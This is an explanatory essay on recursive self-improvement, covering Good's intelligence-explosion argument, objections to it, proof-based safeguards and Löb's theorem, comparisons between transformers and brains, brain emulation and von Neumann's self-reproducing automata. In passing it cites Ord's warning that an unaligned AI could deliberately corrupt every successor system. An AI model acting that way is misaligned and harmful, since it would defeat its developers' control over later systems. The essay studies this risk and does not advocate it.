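# Whether a mathematical theory of self-improving intelligence can be built without copying the human brain

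## The question and the terms it needs

A mathematical theory of intelligence would use definitions and theorems to describe what any mind does, whatever it is made of. It would define intelligent action and establish how well any system could do with a given amount of information and computing power, and when a system could rewrite itself without losing its goals or its ability to reason correctly. It would contain no terms for neurons, just as the equations for lift contain no terms for feathers. Nobody has a complete theory of this kind, but mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on parts of one since the 1940s. These parts differ a good deal in what they guarantee and in how closely a real machine could follow them.

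For most of that time, the subject had little to do with engineering. According to Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, that changed in the last few years, as AI companies began to pursue systems that design their own successors. Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, argues that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where such a process would lead.

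### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known reason for wanting such a theory comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

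In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the inference needed to claim that the machine could improve on itself. If people built the machine, and it is a better designer than any person, then it can design something better than the best machine people can design. The argument depends most on what Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent gain that leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains keep halving, they will never total more than about 21 percent.

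Thorstad's main objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) is that research has diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In drug research, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry added large amounts of money and staff while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that using machines as better researchers would not remove this depletion, because it belongs to the problem and not the researcher. Bottlenecks also limit improvement. If nine-tenths of a computation can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster.

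The speed of an explosion also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Many models treat capability, A, as growing continuously according to dA/dt = kAʳ, with k and r constant. Growth is exponential when r equals 1, and A reaches infinity at a finite date when r is greater than 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that real improvement comes in steps. If every round takes at least a month, say, only finitely many fit before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, A stays finite. A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten so quickly that their total length is finite. For example, if the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit within four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could shrink towards zero in this way, though growth could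 still be faster than exponential if they don't.

These objections concern how fast and how far self-improvement could go. They do not rule out the smaller claim that a machine good at design could build a somewhat better one. That claim is enough to raise the problem of control, because nothing in Good's reasoning determines what the better machine will aim at. Good (1959) had already seen this in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He expected an "explosion" once a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, began designing its replacement. He thought the outcome could be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The lecture does not explain how to do that, or how the aim would pass from one machine to the next.

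### Recursive self-improvement

The process in Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement. In this process, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, in itself or through successors. A successor is the agent that results when an agent builds another or changes itself. The definition covers more than a single program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Usage of the term is unsettled. At a meeting in October 2026, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable, but its members soon found that they had to agree on what they meant by it, for instance whether a process counts if people still carry out some of the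 steps.

The word "recursive" separates the idea from ordinary learning, a distinction Good made in his 1959 lecture. In his account, an organization with an aim and a procedure for reaching it learns if experience leads it to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He called improving the method of modification "learning of type II." A student who works through algebra exercises gets better at algebra. If the student also discovers that self-testing works better than rereading, they get better at learning algebra, and probably at learning chemistry too.

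Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts self-changing software into three levels:

- Self-modification changes the code without making it any better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own text to escape detection and go on doing exactly what they did before.
- Weak self-improvement raises performance while the underlying method stays roughly the same. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions against a fixed score, belongs here. Gains of this sort tend to dry up.
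- Strong self-improvement is the recursive kind. Each version is better than the last at producing the next, and the original algorithm may give way to a completely different one, more than once.

A program can improve its own code and still fall short of the strong level. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. When it is applied to itself, the first pass might yield a 20 percent improvement and the second 3 percent, with no further gains after a few more passes. Adding memory does not count either, because it does not make a system better at improving itself. To count, the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

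Yampolskiy expects a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, but this prediction is disputed, so it is better kept out of the definition. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a criterion that is easier to test, namely that each successor must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work. Rapid progress in calendar time is weak evidence that this criterion is met, because an industry can speed up by adding machines and money even while each improvement takes more work than the last. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, place nearly all current language-model systems at Yampolskiy's weak level.

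### Agents, utility and evidence

Much of the vocabulary in theories of self-improvement comes from the study of rational choice. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, usually in pursuit of a goal. A delivery robot, for example, observes through cameras and acts by turning and stopping. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The robot's utility function might give 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to one that arrives late and 0 to one that never arrives.

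The robot has two ways across town. The main road always makes the parcel late. The bridge is open on 80 percent of mornings, and the parcel then arrives on time. If the bridge is closed, the robot gets stuck and the parcel never arrives. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The main road has an expected utility of 6, the utility of a late delivery, and the bridge has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic rule of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", so the robot should take the bridge.

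Evidence can reverse that choice. Suppose a warning light shines on 90 percent of the mornings when the bridge is closed and on 10 percent of the mornings when it is open. Out of 100 mornings, the bridge is closed on 20, and the light shines on 18 of those. It is open on the other 80, and the light shines on 8 of those. The bridge is therefore open on 8 of the 26 mornings when the light shines, so once the robot sees the light, its probability that the bridge is open should drop from 80 percent to about 31 percent. The expected utility of the bridge drops to about 3.1, and the main road is now the better choice. Bayes' theorem is the general rule for revising a probability this way. The starting figure, 80 percent here, is the prior probability.

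Good's 1965 paper combined the two rules into an account of rational behaviour in which an agent works out the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, then maximizes expected utility. The account does not mention a brain. Good added that a rational agent must also allow for the time and effort of handling information, including theorizing. This requirement is easy to leave out of a theory but can become the main difficulty when building a real machine.

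### Computation and proof

Something is computable if a program can work it out and always finish. Whether a whole number is prime is computable, because a program can try dividing it by every smaller number above 1 and then stop. Whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is uncomputable, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Running the program can't always settle this, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day. No other method can work for every program either. If a checker existed that was always right, a programmer could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would loop forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

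A computable problem can still be impractical to solve. Perfect chess is computable because the game has finitely many positions, but no existing computer could finish the calculation. An ordinary program could never reach an uncomputable ideal exactly, however much computing power it had.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules against which proofs can be checked mechanically. A toy system might have one axiom, "0 is even", and one rule, "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". The proof that 4 is even has three lines: 0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even. A computer can check each line against the axiom and the rule without using the meaning of "even". This makes proof attractive as a safeguard for self-modification, which is any change a system makes to its own program. A machine could leave its program unchanged until it had a checked proof that a change was good.

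How far that safeguard can go depends on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents it, is that no consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

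A stronger system may be able to supply the missing proof, but then that system's consistency is in question. This is a practical problem for a machine that trusts only proofs. Its own rules give it no proof that they are free of contradiction, and a related result, Löb's theorem, makes it hard for the machine to trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

### Three routes to a thinking machine

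In his 1959 lecture, Good distinguished two approaches to building intelligent machines. One imitates the physiology of the brain. The other analyses the activities people call intelligent and reproduces them on any suitable machine. Good saw that engineers taking the first approach might succeed by copying the brain's structure without knowing why it works. A mathematical theory of intelligence is the purest form of the second approach, because the designer derives the machine from a definition of what it should do.

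A third route, the most productive so far, is to set up a system that can change, then train it or search among its variants until something works. Chalmers counts both machine learning and artificial evolution among the possible paths to human-level AI, and doubts that writing the program directly will succeed. He also argues that, beyond a certain point, a more exact emulation of a brain is no more intelligent than a rougher one, so emulation alone does not obviously lead past the human level. Learning algorithms and evolutionary searches leave more room for improvement.

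The routes mix in practice. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, a design suggested partly by the brain, and to learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. Later machines would come from other machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A theory could also describe a trained system that nobody derived from it, provided the system meets the theory's assumptions. Without such a theory, engineers can measure what a trained system does today, but they have much less basis for predicting what will still be true of it after it has rewritten itself.

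### Four questions for any theory

Attempts at a theory of self-improving intelligence start from very different places, and four questions make them easier to compare.

Ord observes that researchers have no generally agreed conception of intelligence to measure. The choice of measure affects the results. Chalmers concedes that an argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence", using any capacity for which having more of it makes a system proportionately better at building systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Sunehag prefers a measure of efficiency called "grasp", the performance a system can reach at each level of computational work when the information it receives is held fixed.

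Self-improvement requires something to propose changes and an evaluator to decide which version is better. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a set of tests or another AI model. Evaluating a general-purpose system is harder than evaluating a narrow one because, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another.

The properties that a theory might guarantee will survive a change include the system's goal, the soundness of its reasoning and its existing skills. A guarantee for one need not cover the others. Errors in preserving these properties can accumulate over successive systems. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it.

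A design for a self-improving intelligence may be uncomputable, computable but only with an infeasible amount of time or memory, or practical to run on a real computer. A theorem about one of these kinds of design does not automatically apply to the others.

Good's argument gives little detail. It defines intelligence as outdoing every person at every intellectual task, but gives no way to measure progress towards that standard. Improvement comes from an act of design that Good does not specify. A favourable outcome depends on the machine being docile, but Good offers no mechanism to ensure this. The paper does not explain how to run such a machine, and Good stated at the outset that it would suggest no blueprint.

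## Whether machine intelligence must copy the brain

People who think a machine can be intelligent without resembling a brain usually appeal to flight. Aeroplanes fly faster and farther than birds, without feathers or flapping wings. The history of flight is more complicated than this analogy suggests, and it bears on both whether engineers have to copy the natural example and whether they need a theory before they can do without it.

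### Flight and the measurement of lift

The Wright brothers did study birds. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built gliders with wings that twisted in a similar way. To work out how large the wings had to be, though, they used an equation:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift, S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air over it, k is a constant for air pressure, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The brothers relied on values for k and C that engineers had published, but their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested as many as 200 model wings and drew up their own tables. They also concluded that the accepted value of k was about 50 percent too high. Their 1902 glider, which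 had longer and narrower wings, flew much as they had predicted from the new figures.

The tables gave the Wrights the lift of a given wing without explaining where lift comes from. Between 1902 and 1906, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski separately worked out the mathematical explanation, which relates lift to the circulation of air around the wing. The Wrights flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903 without it, so engineers achieved flight without copying a bird but also without a theory of lift.

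The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts only part of the analogy with flight. In an essay passage reprinted in *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), he points out that aircraft designers still learn from birds and insects, which he says is why jets now have winglets on their wingtips. He adds that people still can't fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off and land where they like without large, noisy machines.

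Brooks's examples show that an aeroplane can replace a bird only for some purposes, since it is better at crossing an ocean but cannot perch. Similarly, the claim that machine intelligence need not copy the brain is incomplete until someone specifies which abilities the machine should have. Someone designing a theorem prover can ignore much more of human biology than someone designing a robot nurse.

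### One function, many mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the argument a more exact form in his book *Vision* (1982). Marr separated three levels at which a researcher can describe anything that processes information:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices, because the total should not depend on the order in which the clerk enters them.
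- The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the way the system represents information. The register might use decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, or it might use binary.
- The hardware level covers the physical parts, such as gears, transistors or a person with a pencil.

Marr thought that a researcher who studied perception through neurons alone would get no further than one who studied flight through feathers alone.

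"Copying the brain" can mean reproducing its cells, running its procedures on different hardware, or reproducing only the function those procedures serve. Two adding machines must give the same sums, but they can use different parts and procedures. If intelligence is also a function, many mechanisms should be able to perform it, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because it includes mechanisms that nobody could build. A table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation would behave intelligently, but it would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Limits on time, energy and data rule out most mechanisms, and the few that remain could conceivably all be rather like brains.

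A machine can closely reproduce an animal's behaviour using wiring that the animal does not have, as Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a legless worm with about 300 neurons, to a simulated fruit fly body. The worm network received signals from the fly's body, and the team trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked very much like a real fly, though the team calls it "biologically meaningless". The trained network may well account for most of the hybrid's walking ability, so the experiment is not evidence that worm brains are good at walking.

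### What transformers took from neuroscience

Walking is a modest achievement compared with general intelligence. The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is a more demanding test case. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention revises each token's list by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those it scores as relevant. A small network of artificial neurons then transforms each list separately. After many layers, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

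Artificial neurons descend from a model of biological neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. Each one multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I*, Brooks describes neural networks as based very loosely on what people knew about neurons around 1948.

Real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. A neuron's voltage rises as signals arrive, leaks away between them, and triggers a brief spike when it crosses a threshold. The neuron's branches also do some computing. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural network designs, explains that discarding these features made large-scale learning tractable. Attention has even less basis in biology. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*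 (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes it as a circuit designed for the parallel processing of graphics chips.

The learning method is even further from anything biologists have found in the brain. Transformers learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight, or connection strength, contributed to an error. For example, if a chain of two connections multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, an input of 1 produces an output of 6. Suppose the correct output is 5. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.03, because the second connection triples the change. Calculating how far to lower the first weight therefore requires the exact value of the second. In a full network, training changes every weight w by −η × ∂E/∂w, where E measures the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as w grows, and η is a small step size.

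A connection in the cortex has no known way to get that information. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), the evidence suggests that a cortical connection changes in response to the activity of the two neurons it joins, and perhaps to a chemical signal that reaches many neurons at once. Backpropagation also requires a separate backward phase that uses stored activity from the forward phase, and a feedback path whose weights exactly mirror the forward ones. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, calls backpropagation "famously biologically implausible".

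Researchers have proposed many learning rules that are closer to biology, but Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest working systems still depend on backpropagation or methods closely related to it. This is good evidence that engineers can do without the brain's learning rule, but weaker evidence that the brain's rule is worse, because part of backpropagation's success comes from its fit with the available hardware. Graphics chips handle large, dense batches of arithmetic well and sparse local updates badly.

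### What comparisons with brains have found

A network not modelled on the brain might still work like one. To look for such similarities, researchers present the same words or pictures to people (or monkeys) and to a network, then test whether activity in one predicts activity in the other.

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues compared 22 language models with magnetic recordings of brain activity in three people as they listened to ten hours of audiobooks. Early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and deeper layers best matched later responses. Across nine of the models, the average correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of its best match was 0.99. The pattern also appeared in two models that are not standard transformers, but not in untrained networks. In a family of eight models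 that differed only in size, the correlation rose from a statistically insignificant 0.44 in the smallest to 0.96 in the largest. Raugel and colleagues compare this partial convergence to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

A larger study casts doubt on how much of the computation is shared. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages, but the choice of layer made little difference. The models' context-sensitive representations did not consistently beat static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Yang and colleagues conclude that the match may come mostly from stable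 information about word meanings, and much less from a shared procedure. The two studies do not flatly contradict each other, because the scanner took one image every two seconds, which is too slow to show the order of events in the first half-second after a word.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to human ratings of word meaning on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive).

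In vision, the most accurate networks are no longer the best models of the brain. Linsley and colleagues tested how well image-recognition networks predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. The predictions improved with accuracy until the networks scored about 70 percent on ImageNet, a standard test with labelled photographs. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond it, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. One 2023 network that outscored people at recognition matched the neurons no better than a network from 2019.

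Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognize an object. The most accurate networks relied on different clues, including background textures and labels in the image. When the team trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the match with monkey neurons improved. Networks can therefore recognize objects in a more human way, but they don't need to in order to be accurate.

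### Reasons to stay close to the brain

The simplest reason to study the brain is that it is the only natural example of general intelligence. Brooks calls human beings "the only model we have". He accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a person, but he expects engineers to learn a lot from people. He also thinks people would find a more humanlike machine easier to understand. This is a good argument for looking to the brain for ideas, but it doesn't imply that other designs will fail, just as the lack of wheels on land animals didn't imply that carts would fail.

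Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) makes the more ambitious argument that efficient general learners will tend to resemble the brain whether or not anyone sets out to copy it. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a prior over possible models of the world, an initial utility function and a general learning algorithm. It learns almost everything else and also applies its learning to its own internal processes. Cannell counts AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as one formal version of the idea, though a useless one in practice.

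Cannell's case that the brain is such a machine starts from the genome, which can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons but not in a human one. Evolution therefore had to build large brains from repeated modules and leave most of the detail to learning. In an experiment from 2000, surgeons rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that region developed visual features and supported some sight. Blind people who navigate by echoes also use brain regions that normally serve vision. Cannell argues that if a general algorithm produces most of the brain's abilities, then what a mind becomes depends mainly on its data, and machines that run similar algorithms on similar data should end up with similar minds.

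A commenter on the essay objected that the same functions are found in much the same places in different people's brains, and even across species, and that damage to one region can cause a specific disability that never fully heals. The commenter also noted that the deep learning systems of the time needed far more examples than people do, which suggests that people start with stronger built-in assumptions. Cannell replied that damage to hardware also destroys the software learned on it, so lasting disabilities are compatible with both views. That reply is fair, but the ferret results don't settle the matter, because they show that the cortex is flexible but not how much the rest of the brain contributes from birth.

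The comparisons with language models fit Cannell's prediction fairly well. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of such work, offers a similar explanation, that better models converge on representations that mirror the structure of the data. The vision results fit badly, because the most capable vision networks moved away from the primate solution. Even if Cannell is right, the resemblance would come from solving the same problem under similar limits, so an engineer could reach a brain-like design without studying the brain.

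Supporters of neuroscience-led AI argue that it would produce better systems. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that AI has explored only "a narrow region of the space of possible architectures". Current systems use a lot of energy, stop learning once training ends and have little contact with the physical world, and brains do better on all three counts. The paper proposes a programme that starts with shared brain-like hardware and later aims for AI supercomputers that draw less than a kilowatt. These are reasons to borrow principles from biology, and the paper distinguishes engineering principles from loose analogies. They suggest that today's designs are wasteful, but wasteful designs can still be intelligent.

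### How far brain emulation has come

Some researchers want to copy the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation of that person. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

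To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of its activity. Maps have advanced quickly. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest yet by number of neurons. Maps of larger brains cover only fragments:

| Animal | Largest map that shows individual connections | Share of the brain |
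|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in about ten versions | All |
| Fruit fly | Over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | All, plus the nerve cord |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 cells | 0.00007% |

Human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the human sample when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map below $100 billion. Images of the whole brain would take at least two zettabytes, or two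 billion terabytes, of storage.

Recording is harder, because it requires a living brain. Nobody has yet captured the individual spikes of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80 percent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to catch every spike. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, but Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) describes a faithful simulation as still an open problem, for lack of data.

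A claim about a fly in March 2026 ran into the same difficulty. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had connected a fly connectome to a virtual body and achieved "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later, Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The model had about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacked learning, and separate controllers trained to imitate real flies controlled the walking. Brunton released the worm-fly hybrid in response to Eon's announcement. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network attached to the body this way might produce a walking fly, and Eon's head of engineering concedes that the model is not a full copy.

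Other projects use brain data but don't aim to copy the brain in this sense. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The imaging cannot resolve single neurons, so the model would be a simulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

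Language models reached their present abilities while the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covered less than a millionth of the brain. This is among the best evidence that machine intelligence does not require copying the brain.

### Why a theory does not follow

Even if the brain need not be copied, it does not follow that a mathematical theory of intelligence can be built. In deep learning, for example, engineers did not copy transformers from brains or derive them from a theory of intelligence. They tried designs, measured the results and kept what worked. The main regularity they rely on is that performance improves predictably with more parameters and data. This is closer to the Wrights' tables than to Kutta and Joukowski's theory of lift, because it predicts how well a larger model of the same kind will score without explaining why.

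The inference also needs the premise that intelligence has a description much simpler than the systems that possess it. Lift turned out to have such a description. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977), Marr warned that some problems may have no simple description, because many processes solve them together and the interaction of those processes is its own simplest description. His example was predicting how a protein folds. In 2020, the trained network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins with high accuracy but did not supply a compact theory of folding.

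Cannell is also wary of short formal definitions, and writes that practical learning machines are "too complex to reduce to a few lines of math". He sides with the economist Robin Hanson, who expects intelligence to consist mostly of accumulated detail. Yet Cannell's own view allows for a more limited theory. If a small, general algorithm learns nearly everything else, mathematicians might be able to describe that algorithm even though nobody could summarize what it learns.

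A theory of the learning algorithm would be only part of a theory of self-improvement. It could establish how quickly a system learns, or whether a rewritten version would learn faster. But a trained system's goals are mostly learned, so a theory of the algorithm alone would not show whether a rewrite would preserve them.

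## Von Neumann's theory of machines that build more complex machines

A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In the late 1940s John von Neumann, a mathematician who was also designing early computers, asked whether every machine must be more complicated than what it makes. If so, a line of machines that built their own successors would get simpler with each generation, and recursive self-improvement would be impossible.

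Von Neumann allowed that some aspects of intelligence might have no short mathematical description. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he suggested that the wiring of the brain's visual system might be the simplest definition of what makes two shapes look alike. But he could state his question about machines that build machines without mentioning the brain, and his answer did not depend on what the machines were made of.

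### The critical size

The lecture presents two observations that seem to conflict. If machine A can build machine B, A must in some way contain a complete description of B, along with equipment to read the description and carry it out, so A should be more complicated than B. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more complicated over long periods of evolution.

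Von Neumann gave a fuller answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death and published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). By "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", so a machine ranks high if it can do difficult things, however simple its structure. He proposed that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". (Good wrote of an "explosion" ten years after these lectures.) Von Neumann guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the critical size, but admitted he had no good estimate.

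### A machine that builds itself from a description

Von Neumann needed only one example to show that complication does not have to decline. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In 1948 he described eight kinds of part: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, a device that joins parts and a device that cuts them apart. He chose parts of medium size because parts as capable as whole organisms would leave nothing to explain, and atoms would turn the problem into one of physics and chemistry. He accepted that taking the parts for granted left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half.

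The machine has three units and a description, a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. The description of any machine X is written φ(X).

- The constructor, A, reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on and off in the right order.

If the attached description is φ(A + B + C), the machine can reproduce:

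1. C starts B, which turns the one description into three.
2. C starts A, which uses up one description to build a new A + B + C.
3. C attaches the second description to the new machine and cuts the machine loose.
4. The parent keeps the third description and can start again.

In von Neumann's version, B makes only two descriptions, which leaves the parent without one. Burks pointed out that if B made a third, the parent and its offspring would both be complete machines.

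This design avoids an infinite regress. A description of everything in the machine would have to include the description itself, which would have to include another description, and so on. Von Neumann's machine instead uses one description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it as a string of marks. The description has to cover only A, B and C, because B gives the new machine a copy of the description.

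Copying a machine directly could change it, because the copier would have to stimulate each part to find out what it was, and that could set off other parts. A description doesn't change while B reads it. Von Neumann also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description by inspecting itself would run into a logical paradox. He may have been too pessimistic. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of later work, counts self-inspection as a second workable method and suggests that strands of RNA may have reproduced that way before there was life.

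Cells use DNA in both of von Neumann's ways. They read it to make proteins and copy it when they divide. He compared his description to a gene in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. He added that a real gene probably holds a few cues rather than a complete description.

### How changes are inherited

The constructor can build any machine it has a description of, including one more complicated than itself. Let D be an extra device, such as a red lamp. A machine A + B + C with the description φ(A + B + C + D) will build a machine with a lamp, and that machine's descendants will have lamps too. In this case the extra complication comes from the description, which somebody had to write.

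Random changes, which von Neumann called mutations, can also alter the description. A change to the part that covers A, B or C produces a child that is probably sterile. But if a change to the part that covers D turns the red lamp into a blue one, the child and every later generation have a blue lamp, because B copies the altered description. A change to the parent's own A, B or C, rather than to the description, usually prevents it from reproducing properly. Painting the parent's lamp blue would not affect the child, because A works only from the description.

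The ability to reproduce therefore survives any change to D that does not interfere with the other units. This limited stability does not cover goals or reasoning. Von Neumann distinguished his machine from growing crystals by inheritable mutation, since crystals also make more of themselves but nobody counts them as self-reproducing. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university notes, argues that evolution was his real subject and that he considered self-copying alone trivial. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, similarly says he wanted machines that could also do useful tasks, which might become more complex as the machines evolved.

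Von Neumann saw that a machine could also edit its own description in response to outside events and so pass the results of its experience to its descendants. This is close to deliberate self-improvement, but he wrote only that the idea needed a lot more analysis. He could not fully answer whether machines could evolve into more efficient types, because "efficiency" needed a clearer definition. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (2023) returns to the question but, by its own account, can add little to his remarks.

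To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann moved his machine to an infinite grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He stopped work on the manuscript in about 1953, and Burks completed the construction. Programmers have since run versions of it on ordinary computers. The construction proves that a self-reproducing machine is possible, but von Neumann did not try to show that his design was the smallest or the best.

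### Kleene's theorem and a program that prints itself

The logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a more general result about self-description in 1938. His second recursion theorem implies that a programmer can always write a program as if it had access to its own text, even if it cannot read that text from a file. *The Recursion Theorem*, an online chapter on computability, states it in roughly this form. For every program p that takes two inputs, there is a program q such that, for every input r,

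q(r) ≃ p(q, r)

The symbol ≃ means that both sides give the same result or both run forever. On the right, p receives the text of q as data. For example, if p counts the letters in any text it receives, then q counts the letters in its own text.

To prove this, let s(x) be, for any program x, the text of the program "on input r, run x on the inputs x and r". Producing s(x) from x takes only simple text editing. Let v be the program that receives x and r, computes s(x), and then runs p on s(x) and r. Now let q be s(v). Running q on r runs v on v and r, which in turn runs p on s(v) and r. Since s(v) is q, the result is p(q, r).

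The first application in Moschovakis (2010), *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, is to self-reproducing machines. If p simply prints its first input, q must print itself. In the programming language Python, one such program is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

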